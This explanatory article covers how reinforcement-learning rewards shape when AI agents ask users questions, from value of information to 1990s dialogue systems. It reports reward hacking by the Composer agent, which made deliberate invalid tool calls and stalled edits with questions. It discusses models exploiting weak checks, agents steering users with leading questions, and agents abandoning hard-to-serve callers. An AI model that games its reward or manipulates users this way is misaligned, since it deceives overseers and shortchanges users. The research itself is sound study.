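# Designing rewards so that AI agents do not over-question, steer or burden their users

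## How are agents trained to talk to users?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as searching the web, editing files or making a booking. When a request is unclear, it can also ask the user a question. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks repeatedly, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Training gives the agent no incentive to learn anything the designer leaves out of the reward.

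Agents are often trained with a success-only reward, which depends only on whether some check judged the task complete. *Learning to Explore* (2026), a paper on training agents to try unfamiliar options, describes the usual signal as sparse and binary, based on whether the agent completed the task. This reward ignores the user's time, and the check may pass a finished task that is not the one the user wanted. An agent can therefore score well while asking too many questions, steering users toward easier tasks, or handing work back to them. Designers need to discourage these behaviors without teaching the agent to stop asking questions altogether.

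### One episode, from request to reward

Suppose a user writes to an assistant, "Please book me a hotel for the conference in Lisbon." The user wants to stay three nights from Tuesday, pay at most 180 euros a night, and be within ten minutes' walk of the venue, but doesn't say so. The request and these unstated details together make up the original goal, which is what the user wanted before the agent said anything.

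The agent first makes a tool call (a structured command to another program) that opens the conference website and returns the venue's address. It asks the user which nights they need, then asks about price, and the user answers both questions. A hotel search returns fourteen places across the city, so the agent asks how far the user is willing to walk. It books a room eight minutes from the venue and sends a confirmation. A checking program compares the booking with the original goal and gives a reward of 1. The reward would have been 0 if the agent had booked the wrong nights.

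That whole run, from the first request to the end, is called an episode. Its record is a trajectory, written τ (the Greek letter tau), which lists each action the agent took and what came back, in order. The agent's policy is its learned rule for choosing the next action. In a language model, the policy is a set of probabilities. Given the request and everything that has happened so far, the model might have a 40% chance of asking about price and a 35% chance of searching for hotels immediately. Training adjusts these probabilities without anyone writing a rule that the agent should ask about price before searching.

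*Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2026) uses two quantities, R(τ) and U(τ), to describe how an episode went. R(τ) is task performance, the sum of all rewards in the episode, which textbooks call the return. Under a success-only reward, it is 1 or 0. U(τ) is the number of actions in the episode that need something from the user. The hotel episode has R(τ) = 1 and U(τ) = 3, since the agent asked three questions and the confirmation needed no reply. Training with a success-only reward aims to maximize the average R(τ), regardless of U(τ).

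Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, trained agents on the simplest form of such a reward. The agent earned 1 if it completed the task within its rules and 0 otherwise. The tasks were customer-service cases, 115 from retail and 50 from an airline, with a language model playing the customer. The benchmark that supplied the tasks also required the agent to tell the customer certain facts, such as how many items were in stock, to earn the reward. Zhao and colleagues dropped that requirement because they had observed that it interfered with learning correct tool use.

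They defend the bare reward because it leaves the agent free to reach the right outcome through any conversation and offers no output format or tool syntax to exploit. The second point is sound but limited. The first has a drawback, because the agent can also succeed through a tiresome conversation. Up to the limit of 30 turns, a booking made after twelve questions earns the same reward as one made after two.

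### Asking as an action

An agent can ask the user a question through an ordinary tool, which it calls the same way it would call a hotel search. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when agents should seek clarification, includes the definition of one such tool, "ask_user", as the models received it. According to its description, the model should use it "when the task is ambiguous or you need specific details to proceed". The only required field is the text of the question.

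In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the agent calls either a task tool or the ask_user tool at each step, and the user's reply comes back in the same form as a search result. A single policy therefore chooses between asking the user to clarify the request and taking any other action. If episodes that include questions score well, training makes the agent ask more often.

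Commercial products have such tools too. Anthropic's developer documentation describes AskUserQuestion, a tool that lets its Claude models pause their work to ask the user multiple-choice questions. Each call can contain one to four questions, which complicates U(τ) a little. The model writes the questions and the two to four options for each, so it picks the answers the user sees first and has some influence over what the user chooses. Developers can add an "Other" box for free text.

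### Learning from a group of attempts

The most common method for updating an agent's policy from rewards is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath* for mathematics problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as fast becoming the standard for agents. The agent attempts the same task several times, often eight, and each attempt gets a value, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of spread). Suppose a hotel booking earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and six of eight attempts succeed. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets a value of about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its value is positive and less likely if it is negative. *Targeting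 Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the basic method assigns this one value to every piece of text the agent wrote during the attempt. A needless question in a successful booking therefore gets the same +0.58 as the search that found the hotel. If all eight attempts succeed, every value is zero, so the agent learns nothing from the fact that one attempt included two questions and another nine.

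### Why a program plays the user

When an agent attempts the same task eight times in training, the user has to make the same request each time and respond with no memory of the earlier attempts. People cannot do that, and they could not keep up with the number of replies needed either. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a single training run involves about four million requests to the user, based on some 2,000 tasks, 15 passes through them, eight episodes per task and up to 16 turns per episode. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that every episode uses all its turns and that every turn is a request to the user. At ten seconds a reply, answering that many requests would take more than 10,000 hours, while the training runs took about a day and a half.

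So a user simulator, a program that is now usually a language model, plays the user during training or testing. Lin and Tomlin (2025), in *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, describe the usual method. Designers write a prompt that gives the model a goal, such as exchanging a pair of shoes for a larger size, and a way of behaving, such as being concise. For the hotel task, the prompt would contain the three nights, the 180 euros and the ten-minute walk, perhaps with an instruction to reveal each only when the agent asks. Because the designer wrote these details down, a program can also score the booking by comparing it with them, so the simulator doesn't have to judge anything.

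Sun and colleagues make such tasks in bulk from existing test sets, whose requests are usually precise enough for an agent to complete without asking a question. A language model rewrites each request to keep the intent but drop specifics. The agent sees the vague version, and the simulator uses the precise one to answer the agent's questions.

*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) traces how training for conversational agents has moved from methods that reward whole episodes for outcomes a program can verify to environments in which a language model plays the other party. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) adds that rewards have become more complex along with the simulated users. Designers used a single success signal when simulated users were cooperative and had a clear task, but have added separate reward models for vague or emotional users.

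The alternative is to train on real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor does this with its coding agent, Composer. Cursor turns people's reactions to the agent's work into rewards and releases an improved version as often as every five hours. The paper's rationale is that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. But the method needs a product that a great many people already use. Most research relies on simulated users, even though they tend to be more forthcoming than real ones.

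### UserRL, a suite of practice environments

UserRL is one example of such training, and other researchers have built on it. It has eight "gyms", each with its own tasks, simulated user and scoring rules. In one, the agent has to work out which person or object the user is thinking of. In another, it must talk the user out of a firmly held opinion, and in a third it handles retail and airline requests like those in MUA-RL. Qian and colleagues train the agent on five gyms and hold out the other three to test whether what it learned carries over to kinds of conversation it has not practised.

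Every gym uses the same interface, with at most three moves. *Action* sends a message to the user, *Search* looks something up, and *Answer* submits a solution. The hotel example would fit into TravelGym, where the user wants flights, hotels, rental cars, apartments or restaurants and has preferences that the agent must draw out. The options include good, wrong and irrelevant ones.

TravelGym rewards agents for intermediate steps as well as for the final choice. Picking the best option earns 1.0 and an acceptable one 0.8, while a message that brings out a preference earns 0.2, as does a successful search. Questions that are too vague, or that concern preferences the user does not have, earn nothing and by default carry no penalty. An agent that draws out five preferences therefore earns as much as it would for picking the best hotel. The smaller rewards help an agent early in training, which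 might otherwise go a long time without any reward, but they also reward asking in itself, apart from the final choice.

The suite also lets the designer total an episode's rewards as either a plain sum or a discounted sum, in which later rewards count for less. With the discount factor of 0.8 that Qian and colleagues list in their settings, a reward of 1 counts as 0.51 on the fourth turn and 0.13 on the tenth. Discounting can therefore favour short conversations even without an explicit penalty for asking questions.

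In their experiments on three of the UserRL gyms, Yao and colleagues count only *Answer* moves toward U(τ), because the user has to check a submitted answer. They class *Action* moves, which include questions, as interactions with the environment. A low U(τ) in those experiments therefore means that the agent submitted few answers, though it may have asked many questions. The count of 3 for the hotel episode is broader and includes every action that needs the user's response.

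### Three ways to score well and serve the user badly

Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward without doing what its designer intended. Jackson and colleagues report two cases from Composer. Their system at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the agent learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. In the second case, part of the reward depended on the agent's code edits. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not be penalized for code it had not written. The rate of editing fell steeply until the team noticed and changed the reward. The second case shows a deployed agent learning to ask questions for the sake of its score, but it does not show what a success-only reward would produce, because Composer's reward also depended on other things.

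When the reward for the hotel task depends only on success, the agent can fail in three ways. The simplest is asking too many questions. The agent already knows the nights, the price and the distance, but it still asks, "Would you prefer a room on a higher floor?" The question is reasonable on its own, but if it is the eleventh, the user would probably have booked the room faster without help.

An agent can also ask leading questions, whose wording or options make one answer more likely than a neutral question would. For example, an agent booking a hotel might ask, "The conference's partner hotel still has rooms, so shall I take that and save you the comparing?" A busy user might say yes, then find that the hotel is forty minutes away by tram. If the checker accepts whatever the user agreed to, the agent succeeds at an easier task than the user's original one. Asking "How far from the venue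 are you willing to stay?" would not have changed the user's goal.

The last failure is effort shifting, in which the agent leaves the user work it could have done itself and loses no reward for doing so. For example, an agent might write, "Here are fourteen hotels; tell me which are within ten minutes' walk and I'll book one," when it has a map tool and could have measured the distances in seconds. User effort includes the time and work people spend answering, looking things up, checking and repairing, and a count of questions misses most of it. If the agent had also asked for the dates and the price in that message, this episode would have U(τ) = 1, compared with 3 for the good one, even though the user would have spent half an hour with a map.

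## Why does rewarding only success lead to too many questions, and sometimes to too few?

An agent rewarded only for success gains from asking useful questions and isn't penalized for useless ones. Decision theory measures a question's usefulness by its value of information, which is how much the agent can expect the answer to raise its chance of success. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966), and uses it to decide when a language-model agent should question its user and when it should proceed without asking.

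### What an answer is worth

Suppose the agent in the Lisbon example has chosen a hotel but doesn't know whether the user will arrive on Tuesday or Wednesday. Based on the conference programme, it estimates a 70% chance of Tuesday. If it books without asking, its best choice is Tuesday, which succeeds 70% of the time. If it asks and the user answers truthfully, it always books the right day. The value of information is the difference in success rate, 30 percentage points.

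To put this generally, write b for the agent's belief about what the user wants, meaning a probability for each possibility. V(b) is the chance of success if the agent takes the best action it can on that belief, which is 0.7 here. A question q can bring back various answers y, each with probability P(y), and each answer changes the belief to a new one, b_y. The value of the question is:

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) · V(b_y) − V(b)

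The sum averages, over all possible answers, the value of the best action the agent can take after hearing each one, so it is an expected maximum. V(b) is a maximum expectation, because without an answer the agent has to pick one action to cover every possibility.

The value of a truthful answer that the agent can ignore is never negative, because an expected maximum is never smaller than a maximum expectation. An agent that asks about the day, ignores the reply and books Tuesday regardless still succeeds 70% of the time, since asking did not change the user's plans. An agent that uses the reply well will abandon Tuesday only when, given the reply, another booking is more likely to succeed, so on average it does at least as well.

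A truthful answer can mislead the agent in a single episode. For example, a user who says "I don't want to miss the opening" might be planning to fly in that morning. But the result is about the average over many episodes, which is also what training optimizes. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is the chance of success, so the reward never gives the agent a reason not to ask.

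### Three questions about a hotel

Now suppose the agent could ask about the nights, the price and the walking distance, in that order. It can guess much of this from the conference dates and the user's past bookings, so it would succeed 80% of the time without asking anything. The three answers raise that by 10, 4 and 1 percentage points. The table compares the expected reward for success alone with the expected reward after subtracting 0.05 for each question, as much as 5 percentage points of success would add.

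| Questions asked | Success-only reward | Reward with a charge of 0.05 per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Nights | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Nights and price | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Nights, price and distance | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The agent does best under the success-only reward by asking all three questions. With the charge, it does best by asking only about the nights, because asking about price gains 4 points and loses 5. If 5 points is a fair measure of the user's trouble, asking all three questions leaves the user no better off than asking none.

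Dong and colleagues turn this comparison into a rule. The agent subtracts the burden of each possible question from its value and asks the question with the highest positive result. If no result is positive, it gets on with the task. A language model estimates these quantities as it works, without being trained to do so, by giving a probability to each thing the user might want and simulating how the user would answer.

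The value of a question also depends on the stakes. In one test, the reward is 1 for correctly guessing an animal and 10 for correctly diagnosing a disease. A question that raises the chance of success by one percentage point therefore adds 0.01 to the expected reward in the animal game and 0.10 in the diagnosis. If each question deducts 0.05 from the reward, the agent should ask this one only in the diagnosis.

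The rule counts only the value of the next question, which can make an agent stop too soon. "Do you collect points with a hotel chain?" may be worth nothing until the agent also asks which chain. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, point out that some questions are valuable mainly because they make later ones useful. Over a whole conversation, the values of the successive questions add up to the total improvement, because the belief after one answer is the starting point for the next question. The hotel agent's three questions are worth 15 points together.

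### Why useless questions survive

The question from the previous section about a room on a higher floor has no value if the checker ignores the floor. According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a framework for assistants that act on their own initiative, the pure information value of asking cannot be positive if the answer leaves the agent's beliefs, its permissions and the value of its later actions unchanged. Any penalty for asking would make the value negative. Without a penalty it is exactly zero, so episodes with the question receive the same average reward as episodes without it, and training does not discourage the question.

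Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how such behaviours change during GRPO training. Let p be the share of attempts that contain a behaviour, and let g be how much more reward those attempts receive than the others, in standard deviations. The log-odds of the behaviour (the logarithm of p divided by 1 − p) then change at a rate proportional to g · p · (1 − p). The behaviour spreads if g is positive and dies out if g is negative. If g is close to zero, the behaviour stays "frozen" at the frequency it had when reinforcement learning began. Reflection AI used the formula to predict which misbehaviours training would amplify or suppress, including formulaic answers and unnecessary formatting. The formula also implies that if pointless questions barely affect reward, an agent that picked them up from example conversations earlier in training would keep asking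 them at about the same rate.

Training can also make useless questions more common by strengthening a general habit of asking. This happened with Beam, Reflection AI's model for coding and agent work. Its tool-use tasks rewarded only success. In 59% of them, the model asked a simulated user follow-up questions, over an average of about 13 turns. Some of the tasks required this because the user did not give all the information at the start. After training on this data, the model began asking unnecessary questions in other kinds of conversation.

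The success-only reward may not have been the only cause, since the model had also learned from example conversations, about 17% of which involved working with a user or using tools. Reflection AI responded by adding two penalties to the reward for helpfulness in conversation, one for unnecessary content, such as needless follow-up questions, and one for withheld content, such as asking for clarification instead of answering. Together, the penalties made such questions less frequent. Sun and colleagues also found that agents asked more burdensome questions when trained without a penalty for user effort.

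### When asking can lower the chance of success

The proof that asking never hurts assumes that a question uses up nothing the agent needs for the task. This assumption often fails in training. Many episodes have a turn limit, such as the 30 turns in MUA-RL, and an agent with one turn left can ask about the price or book the room, but not both. A language model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a long exchange with the user leaves less room for search results. If a question would raise the chance of success by 4 percentage points and a search in its place would raise it by 6, the best policy is to search. Designers can also deliberately discourage asking with a turn penalty, a fixed amount subtracted from the reward for each exchange with the user.

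The proof also assumes an honest user whose answers the agent interprets correctly. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for simulated people, shows that this assumption can fail. Of the simulated users' answers, 78% added details that were not in the task, and 9% contradicted the task. Runs with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. When runs of the same task were compared, those with a question scored higher than those without one for four models and lower for five. Asking would do no harm on average if the agent knew how unreliable the answers were and gave them less weight, but it can do harm if the agent believes every answer.

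### Training with no one to answer

If a training task has no user, nobody will answer the agent's questions, so asking one can only use up a turn or end the attempt early. The same success-only reward that encourages an agent to ask three questions about a hotel will then teach it not to ask any.

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn develops this idea in *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* (2026), an essay about why language models cheat on tasks or pursue them by unacceptable means. The essay starts with a model in training that has tried every legitimate way to solve a coding problem. The model could tell the user that it is stuck, but if the training environment has no simulated user, it can earn a reward only by continuing, which can include exploiting a weakness in the check. After many such tasks, the model may learn a general rule never to stop.

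A developer might try to fix this by adding tasks in which the right response is to go back to the user. For example, the user could ask for a change to a file that does not exist, and the model would earn the reward by saying so. But the model can discover a missing file within seconds. If all the impossible tasks are quick to recognize as impossible, the model can learn to report problems only early in a task. 1a3orn adds that a model that started out willing to report problems on both short and long tasks could lose the habit on long ones, because training would never reward it there.

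Even wide coverage might not be enough, because there are many good reasons to go back to a user. A software engineer might say that a request is possible but unwise, that the finished work differs slightly from the request, or that three points need clarifying before work can start. The companies and contractors that build training environments may reward different responses to the same situation. A model could then do best by recognizing which kind of environment it is in and adapting to it. When it cannot tell, carrying on with the task is the safest way to earn a reward. 1a3orn compares this to training on human ratings, where disagreement among raters may push a model toward vague answers that all of them find tolerable.

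1a3orn calls these guesses "speculative and uncertain" and admits having no direct evidence that simulated users are careless or inconsistent. 1a3orn suspects inconsistency because suppliers vary and because simpler tasks, such as mathematics problems, don't obviously need a user. 1a3orn also suggests that the same single-mindedness could come from developers training models on tasks the models usually fail, which would reinforce something like desperation. *we need to rl less* (2026) makes that kind of pressure its main explanation.

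The first step of the argument is the strongest, since training cannot reinforce an action that never earns a reward. The claim about inconsistent environments is harder to judge, and Beam's behaviour counts somewhat against it. Beam carried its habit of asking questions from tasks with a simulated user into conversations that didn't need it, whereas 1a3orn's account suggests it would ask only in environments that rewarded asking. As a direct test, 1a3orn suggests that a team of four to ten people spend a month or two studying a random tenth or fifth of the environments used to train a model.

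Current models often fail to ask. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) gave each of 300 programming and database tasks several gaps, ambiguities or contradictions that an agent could resolve only by asking. Four leading models succeeded on 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts when they received all the missing information at the start, but on 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex resolved only 14% of the problems that called for a question.

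Trinh and colleagues blame training that rewards task completion or human approval, because neither penalizes an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem. They infer this from how finished models behave, and whether it holds depends on the training tasks. If a task leaves out the user's price limit but the checker tests for it, a wrong guess scores 0 and the agent does better by asking. If every training task comes with full instructions, the agent never encounters a case where asking would help.

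### A robot that has to ask which cup

*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested how the choice of reward affects a robot's use of questions. In its Ask-to-Act task, a simulated robot in a home receives an instruction such as "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table", but the home contains several cups and the user wants a particular one. The robot has to explore to find the cups and work out which one to fetch. At each step it can use one of 116 physical skills, such as picking up an object, or ask a yes-or-no question about the object's appearance, location or size.

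The researchers trained a small model that takes in images and text with a five-part reward. The robot earned 10 points for completing the task, 2.5 for each intermediate goal, such as picking up the right cup, and up to 1 in total for useful questions. It lost 0.05 for each question beyond the minimum the task required and 0.01 at every step. For comparison, they trained the same model by imitation on about 40,000 successful example runs.

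They then tested both versions in unfamiliar rooms and on tasks with new combinations of ambiguity. The question ratio in the table is the number of questions asked divided by the minimum needed, so a robot that asked the minimum would score 1.

| Training | Success, new rooms | Question ratio, new rooms | Success, new tasks | Question ratio, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 89.8% | 2.6 | 65.2% | 2.5 |
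| Imitation | 48.2% | 1.5 | 34.1% | 0.8 |

The robot trained by reinforcement learning succeeded far more often but asked about two and a half times as many questions as it needed. On the new tasks, the imitation-trained robot asked fewer than the minimum, which Ramrakhya and colleagues think may help explain its lower success. The extra questions are unsurprising because the penalty for them was small. Each question over the limit reduced the reward by 0.06, including the penalty for the step, and training also discounted later rewards by 1% a step, so any delay reduced them slightly. With both effects counted, an extra question was worth asking if it raised the chance of success by roughly two percentage points, compared with five in the hotel example.

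When the researchers stopped rewarding useful questions and rewarded only progress through the intermediate goals, the robot asked 3.8 times the minimum number of questions in new rooms and succeeded 34.9% of the time. A program that picked one of the possible objects at random and carried it to the right place succeeded 37.3% of the time. Most of the robot's questions evidently achieved very little, yet training did not eliminate them.

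Ramrakhya and colleagues also tried a reward that was close to success-only, with 10 for success and a loss of 0.01 per step. The resulting robot asked no questions and never succeeded. The untrained robot probably almost never completed the whole sequence of exploring, asking, fetching and placing by chance, so it had no successes to learn from, while each question used up a step and so reduced the reward. Yet the robot could hardly have done well under this reward without asking, since a version trained with the full reward but unable to ask questions did no better than random choice.

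In a further experiment, the robot could ask up to four questions more than the minimum without a penalty. Both success and the question ratio rose as the allowance grew.

### When training stops short of the best policy

The value-of-information argument describes the best policy under a given reward, but training does not always find that policy or stay with it. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026), a paper on training teams of language-model agents, gives an example from web search, another way of gathering information. One version trained the searching agent on whether the final answer was correct. At step 300 of training, 99.5% of runs included a search and 26.0% of answers were correct. By step 400, no run included a search and accuracy had fallen to 21.8%, and by step 500 it was 19.2%.

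The reward gave the agent no incentive to stop searching, since its answers got worse when it did. Only half the runs at step 300 produced a final answer, compared with 99.3% at step 400, so giving up searching may have been an easy way to avoid unfinished runs. Once the agent had stopped, it had no successful searches to learn from. The experiment did not isolate the cause, and it involved a search engine rather than a user, but an agent could stop asking users questions in the same way if asking made it less likely to finish.

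Pranav M R and colleagues found that agents can ask too little even when questions carry no penalty. Their assistant helps people describe a picture they want. The researchers removed details from a full description, let the assistant question a simulated user, and rewarded it for the share of missing details it recovered. During training, the assistant had to ask one question for each missing detail unless the user lost patience first. With a patient user, training raised the share the assistant recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%.

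When the researchers let the trained assistants decide when to stop, with a limit of twice as many questions as missing details, the assistants stopped too soon. The average number of questions fell by between 0.45 and 4.78, depending on the assistant and the user's patience, and the share of details recovered fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. A penalty for asking cannot explain this, because the reward had none. A better explanation is that the assistants never practised deciding when to stop. Training taught them which questions to ask, but they did not choose how many, so no reward depended on their judgement of when they knew enough.

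An agent can also ask too rarely and waste the questions it does ask. In PersonaCUABench, users left out requirements most often when they wanted information rather than an action. On those tasks, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of cases. Across all models and tasks, agents asked 609 questions. Only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated and 23% were unrelated to any requirement.

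## What did earlier dialogue research learn from charging for each turn?

Researchers penalized dialogue systems for taking up users' time long before agents ran on language models. In the late 1990s, researchers began applying reinforcement learning to telephone systems that looked up flights or read email aloud. These systems chose from a few prepared prompts and misrecognized callers' speech so often that each exchange risked another error. Designers therefore had to decide early on how much to penalize each turn relative to a failed call.

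### Dialogue design as a cost to minimize

Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert (2000), in *A Stochastic Model of Human-Machine Interaction for Learning Dialog Strategies*, treated the design of a dialogue as the problem of minimizing a weighted cost. Their simplest example is a system that has to get a day and a month from a caller. Its cost is:

C = W_i · N_i + W_e · N_e + W_f · N_f

N_i is the expected number of exchanges, N_e the expected number of wrong values and N_f the expected number of values left blank. The designer chooses the three weights.

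A dialogue system that needs a day and month can ask for both together, ask for them one at a time, or say goodbye without asking. Separate questions take one more exchange, but the system mishears short answers less often. Suppose the penalty is 1 for each exchange, including the goodbye, 10 for each wrong value and 5 for each blank value, and the system mishears each value 30% of the time after a joint question and 10% of the time after a separate one. The expected total is 2 + 6 = 8 for the joint question, 3 + 2 = 5 for separate questions and 1 + 10 = 11 for hanging up, so the system should ask separately. On a bad line, where the error rates are 60% and 45%, the totals are 14, 12 and 11, so the system should hang up.

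For a flight-information system, Levin and colleagues used a cost function with more terms. It penalized turns, records retrieved from the database, presenting more records than a person could comfortably take in, and ending without giving the user any data. The system learned by talking to a simulated user. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (Walker, 2000) reports that the system learned to wait to query the database until it knew many of the details needed to find a suitable flight. The penalties for data made the extra questions worthwhile, since a vague query would have returned far too many flights.

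### Two telephone systems tested on people

Walker trained a system called ELVIS, which let people hear their email over the phone. It could lead callers through short menus or wait for them to say what they wanted, and it had several ways of summarizing a folder and reading out messages. In 219 training calls, 73 people used a version that chose among these options at random. After each call they filled in a survey that gave a satisfaction score of up to 40.

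Walker had argued that no simple reward would do. The effort a task takes varies with the task, and a system can reduce satisfaction by confirming every utterance without completing more tasks. Satisfaction alone does not show whether the caller got anything done. So Walker used the survey scores to fit a formula for the reward:

Performance = 0.27 · Comp + 0.54 · MRS − 0.09 · BargeIn% + 0.15 · Rejection%

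Comp records whether callers thought they had completed the task, and MRS measures how well the system recognized their speech. The last two terms are the rates of caller interruptions and of system messages saying it had not understood. The formula explained 39% of the variation in satisfaction. It has no term for length, and Walker doubted that measures of length would carry over to other tasks.

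The trained version of ELVIS used menus. Six new users gave it an average satisfaction score of 31.7, compared with 27.5 in training, and the share of calls in which they thought they had finished the task rose from 85% to 94%. Their calls were also longer, averaging 25.8 user turns instead of 20.0. A turn penalty would have counted the extra turns as a loss. Six users is a very small sample, but the training calls show the same pattern. Callers led through menus took more turns than those left to take the lead (21.5 compared with 17.0) but gave higher satisfaction scores (28.9 compared with 25.0). The system understood the callers using menus much better, which probably mattered more to them than the extra turns.

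*Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2000; journal version 2002) used a simpler reward. Its system, NJFun, helped callers find things to do in New Jersey by searching a database by activity, place and time of day. The system earned +1 if it searched for exactly the three values in the caller's assigned task and −1 otherwise, regardless of the number of turns. It had 42 situations with two possible actions each, such as confirming a value or moving on, which allows more than four trillion policies.

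The researchers collected 311 training calls from 54 AT&T employees and tested the learned policy in 124 calls from 21 others. The policy opened with "How may I help you?", became more directive when it had to ask again, and confirmed values mainly when the speech recognizer had low confidence. Task completion, which the training rewarded, rose from 52% to 64%, a gain that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Users' ratings barely changed. Their willingness to use NJFun regularly went from 2.87 to 2.72 on a five-point scale, a difference well within chance.

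NJFun did not need a turn penalty because its design kept calls short. It asked for each detail at most twice, so a caller spoke no more than 12 times before the search. Singh and colleagues also removed choices they considered obviously bad. They did not let NJFun say goodbye in its opening state, which they note Levin's simulated system could do. An agent that writes its own questions has no such limits unless a designer adds them.

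### Twenty points for success, minus one per turn

Simulated callers later made it practical to train on thousands of conversations, and by the mid-2010s a standard reward had emerged:

R = 20 · S − T

S is 1 if the dialogue succeeded and 0 if it failed, and T is the number of turns. *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) used this reward to compare learning algorithms on 18 tasks built with PyDial, a free toolkit for dialogue systems. Simulated callers looked for a restaurant in Cambridge, a restaurant in San Francisco or a laptop, and each call could last up to 25 turns. The tasks varied in how often the system misheard the callers and how forthcoming the callers were.

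Each extra question subtracts 1 point from the reward and success adds 20, so, as with the charge of 0.05 in the hotel example, a question is worth asking only if it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. In the benchmark results, averaged over the six Cambridge tasks, an algorithm called GP-SARSA succeeded 94.4% of the time with a reward of 10.9, while another, DQN, succeeded 91.3% of the time with a reward of 11.3. The formula implies that DQN's calls averaged about 7.0 turns and GP-SARSA's about 8.0. DQN earned the higher reward because it saved about one turn, which is worth 5 percentage points of success, and succeeded only about 3 percentage points less often.

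By the same arithmetic, an agent should quit when the number of turns it still expects to take exceeds 20 times its chance of success. It should ignore turns already taken, because quitting doesn't recover them.

| Turns still needed | Chance of success needed to justify continuing |
|---|---|
| 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 15 | 75% |
| 20 | 100% |

With 15 turns to go, an agent with a 70% chance of success expects to gain 14 points and lose 15 in turn penalties, so it does better by ending the call now. The agents in the benchmark also discounted later rewards by 1% a turn, which raises the chance of success needed to justify continuing from 75% to about 80%.

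Charging for each turn works against users who are hard to serve, such as people the system often mishears or who answer in fragments. Suppose 80% of callers need 5 turns and succeed 95% of the time, and the rest need 15 turns and succeed 70% of the time. An agent that serves everyone succeeds with 90% of callers and earns 11.0 points on average. If it can spot the difficult callers at the start and hang up on them without penalty, it succeeds with only 76% of all callers but earns 11.2 points. Training would favour the second policy, and a designer who looked only at the average reward would see an improvement.

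Casanueva and colleagues tested something close to this with "unfriendly" simulated users, who volunteered almost nothing beyond what the system asked for. On the laptop task, GP-SARSA succeeded with 39.5% of these users, compared with 68.3% of ordinary users at the same rate of speech errors. Its average reward fell from 4.5 to −1.6, which is lower than the score of about −1 that an agent would get by saying goodbye on its first turn. The unfriendly users could still be helped, since a third algorithm, eNAC, succeeded with 75.8% of them and earned 4.1. An agent that had learned to end these conversations early would not have discovered this, because it would have had no successful conversations to learn from.

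The benchmark's agents could say goodbye, but average success and reward do not show how often they did so to give up. The reason to expect that they would is the incentive.

### The right price depends on the task

Raising the reward for success means an agent should continue at lower chances of success. If the reward is 47 points instead of 20, an agent with 15 turns to go should continue if its chance of success is above 32%. Keeping the reward at 20 and adding a 27-point penalty for failure would have the same effect, since only the gap between success and failure affects the decision.

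Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017), in *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, used six simulated domains to look for a better balance between the reward for success and the penalty for each turn. They warn that if the reward for success is too large, the agent has little reason to avoid irritating actions, such as repeating itself, as long as the dialogue succeeds. If it is too small, the agent offers unsuitable results before it has found out what the user needs.

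Trying every balance between success and length would normally mean training a separate policy for each one. Ultes and colleagues instead trained a single policy per domain on 3,000 dialogues. Before each dialogue, they drew new weights for success and length at random and gave them to the policy as an input. They could then set the weights to nine values, plot success and length for each, and pick a point by hand near where success stopped rising. They then trained ordinary policies with the chosen reward and compared them with policies trained on the standard success reward of 20. They kept the turn penalty at 1 throughout.

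| Domain | Details the user can specify | Success, standard reward | Success, chosen reward | Turns, standard reward | Turns, chosen reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 3 | 88.8% | 86.2% | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| Cambridge hotels | 5 | 75.1% | 79.8% | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| San Francisco restaurants | 6 | 62.4% | 65.7% | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| San Francisco hotels | 6 | 66.7% | 69.4% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Televisions | 6 | 75.7% | 80.5% | 7.4 | 7.4 |
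| Laptops | 11 | 44.6% | 54.6% | 7.5 | 8.7 |

The laptop task, which has the most details to settle, gained the most. With its success reward raised to 47, the agent succeeded 10 percentage points more often but took 1.2 more turns. For Cambridge restaurants, the method lowered the reward to 14, and success fell while the dialogues became barely shorter. Ultes and colleagues consider this reduction a mistake by their method.

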